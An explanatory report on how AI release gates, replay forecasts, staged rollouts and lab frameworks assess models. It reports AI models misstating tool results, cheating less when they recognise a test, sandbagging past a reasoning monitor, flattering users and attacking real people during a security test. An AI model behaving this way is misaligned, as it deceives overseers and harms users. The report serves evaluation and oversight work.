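Fresh held-out cases prevent this kind of overfitting, but ten attempts still give the team ten chances to pass by luck. To control that risk, the team can set a maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% risk among them. With a maximum of ten, each attempt gets 0.5%, and a gate that allows no failures needs 528 clean cases instead of 299. The team has to count every attempt, including those on candidates it later abandoned.

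### How often a team can reuse a suite

New cases are expensive, so developers want to know how long they can keep using old ones. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) gave an early answer for release testing in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. Continuous integration means running automatic tests after each change to a program. Their system, which they believed to be the first of its kind for machine learning, calculates how many labelled examples a test needs and warns the team when it has used the test too often.

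They start from the fact that even a single word, "pass" or "fail", tells developers something about the test set. Developers who change their next model in response are slowly fitting it to those examples. To measure a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, their basic method needs:

- about 46,000 labelled examples for one model
- about 63,000 for 32 models, if the developers never see the results
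- about 157,000 for 32 models, if the developers see each result before building the next model.

The last figure is higher because 32 pass-or-fail results can form 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different sequences. Each sequence might lead the developers to different models, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of sequences, so it rises about two and a half times.

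Renggli and colleagues also propose an arrangement that needs fewer test examples. Developers see each result, but the team replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the only possible history is a series of failures, so the test needs no more examples than if the developers saw no results. Developers can then use the old test set to improve later models.

This arrangement suits a release gate because a team usually stops testing when a candidate passes. The email team could use the same 528 cases for up to ten attempts and replace them after the first pass. To keep using the same cases after a pass, the team would need 988 clean cases for ten attempts, because the calculation would have to cover all possible histories.

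In both versions, the people making repairs are allowed to learn only whether the candidate passed, so they have to diagnose leaks with the regression suite. If they read the held-out failures, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the team has used only two of its ten attempts.

Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models practical, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Judging whether an agent's reply gave away private information takes much longer. They found that tests comparing two models need far fewer labels, because only the examples on which the models disagree have to be labelled. If the new model differs from the old one on at most 10% of examples, about 2,200 new labels per model can be enough. This helps less with the leak gate, which measures the candidate against a fixed limit.

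### Systems that accept their own changes

Some AI agents now rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it raises their test score. They may repeat this many times without a person checking, so they are useful for studying what happens when the same gate is reused.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this with small language models solving school mathematics problems. Each proposed change to a model's instructions faced the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the rule "keep it if the score went up" accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of problems, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy. A betting test, similar to the one described for stopping a test early, accepted fewer than one change per run. It limits the risk for each change separately, so the risk over a whole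 run still grows with the number of changes. The experiment covered three model sizes with three runs each.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse across the whole run. Each decision uses part of an error budget, and the test becomes stricter when it reuses old examples. Across three tasks and two models, about 46% of the changes accepted by the simple rule brought no real improvement, compared with about 3% under TRUST.

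They also tried two gates that limit the chance of accepting even one harmful change in the whole run. Over 900 rounds each, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes. Pollanen's tables show the same trade-off, since a gate can avoid nearly all false clearances by rejecting nearly everything.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much looser than its measured results. With the settings used, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. The correction for reused examples also depends on a strength that the user has to choose, and Gao and colleagues do not yet know how to determine it from data. A team could accept these limits when testing an agent's accuracy on trivia questions, but hardly when testing whether it leaks private mail.

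A gate that allows a slight loss at each update can also allow a large loss over many updates, as *TAME* (2026) points out. Suppose the gate allows each release of the email assistant to be up to 3 points worse than the previous one at handling ordinary requests. Ten releases that are each 1 point worse could all pass, leaving the assistant 10 points worse than at the start. The team can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

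*TAME* cites another failure that a test of the current candidate can't detect. If several instructions overlap, deleting one may not change any measured rate, so the gate accepts the deletion. The lost protection matters only later, when the developer switches to a model that needs the deleted instruction.

Reusing an exam can mislead, as a comparison of an old exam with a new one shows. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small model to predict the output of short computer programs. The old exam had 889 questions that the original model had failed, and Schröder had used it in three earlier series of experiments. In the fourth series, all four training runs met the success criterion set in advance, improvement in each of three rounds.

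Schröder then wrote a new exam of 2,340 questions. On it, the first round brought almost no improvement, so the criterion was not met. The first round's gain on the old exam was largely a selection effect like the one described earlier for test suites. But the later rounds helped, and average accuracy on the new exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over the three rounds.

### Whether real gates predict real failures

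Calculations about gates assume that each test is at least somewhat informative. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, tested this assumption for 13 automatic checks on an agent that builds interactive programs for users. Xu compared the results of some checks with the outcomes of 550 programs, and the results of the others with the outcomes of 350. A program counted as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work.

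Only two of the 13 checks clearly distinguished broken programs from acceptable ones after correction for the number of checks. Two others showed weak signs of doing so, and nine showed no detectable sign. Three of those nine never raised an alarm, and another three raised one on at least 96% of all programs. In a separate test, a blank-screen detector missed all 90 screens that people had labelled blank.

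The best check flagged 27% of broken programs and 5% of acceptable ones. It therefore missed 73% of broken programs, compared with 30% in Pollanen's example. With that example's mix of candidates, a team that required candidates to pass every check would need about 35 independent checks of this quality to reach 99% reliability, and only about 18% of good candidates would pass them all.

The software also skipped certain checks on programs it flagged as unsafe to run, and recorded each skipped check as a pass. Across four samples, this happened to 144 of 895 broken programs but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Any check that had to run the program could therefore catch at most about 84% of the broken ones, however well it was designed. For the email assistant, a crashed test run should count as unfinished, and the gate should not pass a candidate until the team has dealt with the crash.

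Xu studied one product over a short period, and the labels came partly from the product's own AI judge. A check can also detect what it should and still fail to predict complaints, if users don't care about that fault. The ordering-agent study by Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between a gate's results and the product's quality. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate blocked 121, always because the agent had given no response. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the AI grader had noted a possible fault.

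### Testing a gate with planted faults

A team can test its gate before relying on it by feeding it candidates with known faults and candidates with no changes. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested a gate with faulty versions of a system that sorts support requests. On each of two datasets, one version had important safety rules removed from its instructions, and another had instructions that pushed it towards certain categories. The gate blocked all four versions.

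That is encouraging, but each test had only about 60 cases, and two of the faults were blatant. Without the safety rules, the share of answers that complied with policy fell from over 90% to zero. With the mildest fault, it fell by about 2 points, or roughly one extra failure. A gate that reacts to such a small difference might also block a system that hadn't changed.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, tested for that kind of false alarm using logs from a business-analysis agent that their team operates. The logs covered 1,136 users and 8,537 exchanges. They randomly split the users into two groups 4,000 times and compared the groups on seven measures. Both groups had used the same agent, so any alarm was false.

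A simple test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent measures with the same alarm threshold would have raised one in about 28%. Most of the excess came from treating exchanges by the same user as unrelated, when a few heavy users could change a whole group's result. Ren and Ahn grouped the data by user and set the alarm thresholds using half of the splits. On the other half, the rate of false alarms across all seven measures fell to 4.5%.

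The corrected gate could catch only fairly large faults. Ren and Ahn altered the logs of one group to imitate a worse agent. For the gate to catch a rise in failed answers 80% of the time, the rate had to increase by 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling from its normal 3.6%. For how often users had to repeat a request, the increase had to be 18.1 points. The gate has not yet been used on a real new version of the agent.

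### A gate used over twenty internal releases

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate used during four weeks of development of a marketing assistant. The gate ran 38 times over more than 20 internal releases. It measured task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and whether answers cited evidence. To pass, a version had to reach the threshold on all five. A narrow miss would hold it for human review, and a severe one would reject it.

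The gate passed 36 runs and rejected two, both at the start. In those two, only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any, and the gate required 80%. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the evidence measure, both versions passed. Removing the safety measure changed no decision, and memory of the conversation scored 100% in every run. The evidence measure was therefore the only one of the five that stopped a release.

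To limit overfitting, the team kept adding cases from internal use, earlier failures and new attacks, so the suite grew from 59 cases to 133. Task success declined slightly as the cases became harder but never fell below 91.5%. Maiorano takes this as evidence against overfitting, since a suite tuned to the system should have produced steady or rising scores. It is only weak evidence, because the system could have overfitted to the old cases while the new ones lowered the average.

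Maiorano also reports that no version that passed later led to a rejection. But the assistant had no outside customers yet, so the study can't show how many faults users would have found. After the second run, the gate never blocked anything. Its 36 passes could mean that the later versions were good, or that the thresholds were too low to catch their faults.

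## Estimating failure rates in ordinary use, before and after release

The email assistant's leak gate measures how often the assistant fails under attack. Most users rarely receive an attack and will much more often meet other failures, such as a reply that mentions a missing attachment. A suite of hard cases can't show how common such failures will be, or reliably show whether a new model makes them more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an example from the company. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, the share of unsafe answers to OpenAI's hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real conversations such answers fell from about 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

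### Replaying earlier conversations

To forecast failures in ordinary use, OpenAI replays earlier user conversations with the release candidate, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. It has six steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps everything up to each message and deletes everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
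3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze.** The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the AI grader's instructions for each one.
5. **Forecast.** The share of replies that the grader flags is the predicted rate after release.
6. **Check.** After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

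For the email assistant, the team might take a request from March in which a user asked the current version to answer a landlord. The candidate would get the same thread and request and write its own reply, using a simulated sending tool so that nothing reaches the landlord. The replay covers only one reply, because the user's next message responded to the current version and may not fit what the candidate wrote. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

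Their study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims of having finished a task. The users had all let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates may not hold for those.

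### How accurate the forecasts were

For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's hard prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three model changes, 13 real-world rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these shifts, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model version failed any of the prompts, so the scores could not show a change. In nine of the 13 cases, the researchers applied the replay retrospectively, to models already in use.

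The GPT-5.4 trial was stricter because they froze their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
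| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple, which a team would want to know before release. It greatly underestimated *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

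Over all 20 categories, the replay did no better than assuming unchanged rates. It came closer in 11 categories, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on tool results. Many rates barely changed between the two models, and for those the old rate is an accurate forecast with no extra work. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay came closer in 8 of 11 categories. But a team doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it makes sense to investigate a forecast of a large increase before deciding whether to block the release.

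To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and users were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software.

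The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but the final ones came after release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the method after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

The typical forecast error is modest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. However, the check after release uses the same grader as the forecast. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured rate may agree closely while both are half the true rate. The team still needs human labels to detect this error.

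The audit for unlisted failures has been tested less, because only one new kind of misbehaviour appeared in the period studied: calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release, but they ran the audit after release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Rare harms, new tools and private data

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The leaks that worry the email assistant's team are rarer. In the invented example, 1 message in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, so a replay of 100,000 messages would include about 10 attacks. If the assistant obeys 1% of them, the team has about a 10% chance of seeing a leak. The team still needs the attack suite to measure how often the assistant obeys planted instructions.

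The team can also use the stored messages to replace its early estimate of how common planted instructions are. If it finds 10 in 100,000 real messages, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 per 100,000. The allowed failure rate then depends much less on guesswork, provided that the search recognises the attacks.

Old conversations can't show how people will use a new feature. If the new version of the assistant can join video calls, for example, no earlier request will involve one. A more capable model may also attract harder requests. For a product's first release, there are no earlier conversations. The team could collect conversations from employees who agree to try the assistant, but employees probably write different mail from customers.

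Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's tools depend on files and services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased candidate use the live services could cause the harm that the team wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second AI model imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the second model had worked without the extra material. When the second model had all of it, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

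Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and without it the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. An outsider could use this method to spot large differences between chat models, but nobody has yet shown that it works for agents such as the email assistant.

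### When a model recognises the test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they look real to the model. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

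A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of the time GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations. It never wrote this in the tests of ability, such as mathematics problems.

Newer models think about testing more often. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure isn't comparable with the 5% for replayed conversations because the model, task and measure all differ. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the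 technical report behind the findings, that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that this matters for monitoring agents in use as well as for testing them.

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a release gate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work on one task.

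Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the other direction. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. A correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. The two studies may be compatible, because peralice's line revealed that behaviour was being measured.

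Anthropic looks for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results.

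The confidence bound behind a release gate allows for chance in the selection of cases. It makes no allowance for a model that behaves differently under test, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the email assistant leaks in 0.2% of attacks when it recognises a test and in 3% when it doesn't. It recognises 90% of the stored mailboxes as tests, and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. (These numbers are invented.)

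- Leak rate in the test: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%
- Leak rate in use: 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 3% = 2.86%

This assistant leaks almost three times as often as the 1% limit allows, but it would still pass a gate that allows 12 failures in 1,940 cases more than 80% of the time.

The team can look for this problem by running the same attacks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the leak rates differ, the gate's result is not a reliable guide to real use. The team can also build its test mailboxes from real ones, with permission and with names changed, and check whether a separate model can tell the test mailboxes from the real ones. Some clues are hard to remove. For example, attacks are so rare in real mailboxes that a planted instruction may itself make the model suspect a test.

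Failures still count even if the model thought it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its task during one of AISI's security tests. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, however, that the failure rate may be higher in a test than in use. A team can therefore block a release because of such failures without assuming that they will be as frequent in use.

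### Releasing to a few users first

A staged rollout is the first time that the candidate meets real users, real tools and real attackers together.

The size of the first share depends on how much harm could occur before the team reverses the release:

expected leaks = share of users × attacks per day × leak rate × days until rollback

At 1,000 attacks a month, the email assistant faces about 33 a day. Suppose the fix for the calendar fault failed completely, so the leak rate is still 35%, and the team needs two days to notice and go back to the old version.

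| Share of users with the new version | Attacks in two days (invented) | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 67 | 23 |

Starting with 1% of users limits both the damage and what the team can learn. In a month, those users would receive about 10 attacks. Even if the assistant leaked in 10% of attacks, ten times the limit, there would be a 35% chance of no leaks. A first month without leaks therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from the leak gate. The trial would, however, quickly reveal a common fault. These users get about 3,300 messages a day, so an assistant that wrongly refuses to open 1% of them would refuse about 33 on the first day.

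The team needs measures that reveal problems sooner than a count of completed leaks would. It can count how often a filter stops the assistant from sending something, how often users undo an action or rewrite a draft, and how often the assistant refuses an ordinary request. It should also check a random sample of outboxes, because users may never notice that their mail has leaked.

These numbers are meaningful only when compared with those of the old version, and the two versions should run at the same time on randomly chosen users. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation, but a team that compared this week's new version with last week's old one could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the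 release. Grouping the results by user is important here too.

Each stage has to last longer when the failure is rarer. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled, the team needs roughly 1,800 requests for each version if the rate rises from 1% to 2%, and about 185,000 if it rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. Some faults also depend on the calendar. A trial in the second week of the month would miss faults caused by the rush of invoices at the end.

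The team should write its stopping rules before the rollout begins, because it will be under pressure to continue once users have the new version. It might roll back the release immediately after a single confirmed leak of private mail to a stranger. It could stop expanding the rollout if wrongful refusals rise by more than half a percentage point. If the team checks the rates daily, its rate-based rules need a sequential test, as a release gate does. The team should also stop expanding the rollout whenever its monitoring breaks down, because failures could then go undetected.

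Rollback time includes the time it takes to notice a fault, decide to roll back, and switch users to the old version. The switch may take minutes, but only if the old version is still available with its own instructions, filters and settings, and can read whatever data the new version has stored. Noticing and deciding can take much longer, for example if the fault appears on a Saturday and nobody on duty has the authority to act. The team can measure rollback time in a rehearsal before the rollout and use the result in the formula above.

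Going back to the old version does not undo what has happened. The assistant can't recall a message it has sent, and an attacker's instruction may remain in its memory and affect the old version too. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies others have made.

Small user trials miss some faults for other reasons. Criminals may not bother to attack a feature that few people have, so attacks may increase just after the full release. People who volunteer for early versions tend to be keener and more skilled than average users. Some harms also develop slowly, such as growing reliance on the assistant's judgement. Some faults, such as flattery like that in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, could even raise a model's score in a trial based on user ratings.

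### When a tested product fails

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies several times in 2026 about failures that their tests had missed. In July, half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer (VentureBeat, 2026). The weakness cited most often was that the tests did not match real-world outcomes. In August, 61% of the respondents who test before release reported such a failure, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) gives 42% for October, but only about half of those failures had reached customers.

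A fall from 61% to about 21% in two months is hard to believe, especially since the August question covered the previous twelve months. The difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded. The 140 August respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and Plumb warns that the results may not hold for the whole market. The surveys also count companies with at least one failure, and a company running fifty agents has more chances of a failure than one running two. The surveys make it plausible that such failures are common, but a team can't use them to estimate how often its own product will fail after passing.

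A product can pass a test because the test differs from real use. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case described by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the result passed its tests. But the agent had stopped the database from storing anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each expected answer. Nobody had written down that the database must store users' data, and no test used unpredictable data.

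Each failure found in use should lead to a new test. Suppose a user complains that the email assistant told a client it had attached a contract when it hadn't. The team reproduces the failure and broadens it into a class of similar failures, as it did with the calendar invitation. Kota's list for a privacy test includes the kind of details that red testers record, along with the person responsible for the repair and the changes that should trigger a rerun, such as a new model or new access rules. Kota advises using a harmless made-up secret in such tests, so that the team never has to copy a customer's private mail into its test suite.

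Complaints reveal new kinds of failure, but they don't give a rate, because users report only what they notice. To estimate the rate, the team needs a random sample of conversations. If reviewers find 12 false claims about attachments in 3,000 replies, the estimated rate is 0.4%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 0.7%. The team adds the category to its replay for the next candidate and compares the measured rate with any earlier forecast. If the forecast was 0.1%, the team can look for the cause of the difference by replaying the released version on recent conversations users had with it. A result near 0.4% would mean that the replay is realistic and that users' requests have changed since the forecast. If the result is again 0.1%, the replay is leaving out something that happens in the real product.

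## How the release decision weighs tests, red teaming and judgement

The email assistant's team may have conflicting evidence when it decides on a release. Suppose the candidate has passed the leak gate and users in a small trial prefer it to the old version, but two experienced testers think it sends things too readily without asking. (This example is invented, as are all the assistant's numbers below.) No gate covers this behaviour, and nobody agreed beforehand how much testers' concerns should count. Someone has to weigh the results, and the decision depends partly on who that is and which evidence they see.

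### OpenAI's order of evidence

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI sets out the following order for the most severe risks:

1. Staff run automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability, each with a warning level fixed in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies or evaluations by outside organisations.
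3. For a model that has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

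This order reserves the slow and expensive evidence for models that seem to need it. The drawback is that the automated tests can miss a problem. If every score stays below its warning level as a result, the group may recommend no further action, and the deep dive never happens. OpenAI reduces this risk by red teaming its most capable models regardless of their scores.

The advisory group has influence but no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without the group.

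### What low and high scores can establish

A low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that a high score does not establish that it has. These tests usually measure something that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack.

A novice would need help with laboratory problems to make a known biological weapon. A model that can't answer questions about these problems is unlikely to help much, but even one that answers them well might not be enough, because the work also takes materials and hands-on skill.

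A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full ability. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse, gives them good tools, and counts any remaining refusals as correct answers. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the warning level of 80%, according to OpenAI's system card. Astra exceeded the warning levels on three of the four tests for the "High" biological threshold, so OpenAI treats it as High. The company calls this a precaution and says that laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

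Astra stayed below the warning levels on all four tests for the next threshold, Critical, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards for biology. However, OpenAI found those levels difficult to set, and for three of the tests it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A low score is weaker evidence when the warning level is uncertain.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it sandbagged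 in the real tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried.

Anthropic has also found it harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that such decisions required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although such an analysis was required only for models that had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

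### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Each Risk Report covers threat models, test results, safeguards and an estimate of the risk that remains for each threat. Anthropic also has to explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

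Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Google DeepMind's process has more in common with OpenAI's. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff investigate how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. They may also move the alert threshold if they find the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when the first estimate was too cautious, but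 a company in a hurry could use the same rule to dismiss a valid warning.

All three companies allow the existence of rival models to affect their decisions:

| Company | Who makes the final decision | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse it | OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
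| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | If this argument plays a major role in going ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind | Google's internal governance | If similar public models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge the added risk of its own release to be low |

OpenAI sets three conditions for lowering its safeguards: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company must announce it, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's version requires more people to agree, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company could report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

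### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the combined changes had probably weakened the main training signal that limited flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

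Before the launch, results on the stored tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of its launch tests measured it, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

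OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from the trial, which it later judged to be "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear from early use and user feedback that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm quickly, and began returning to the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

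The user trial could hardly have caught this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and the trial measured approval again, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. Only the testers' evidence did not depend on users' approval. A team weighing conflicting results should therefore ask which of them could have revealed the suspected fault. Even a very good score does not resolve a tester's doubt if the test could not have revealed the fault.

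After the rollback, OpenAI made personality and similar problems grounds for blocking a launch. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, based on both measurements and testers' impressions. It began adding flattery tests to the launch process and planned to let interested users try some models early and comment directly. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now promises to describe the known limitations of smaller updates too.

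### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on preliminary test results and expert assessments. Without waiting for confirmation, the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August 2026.

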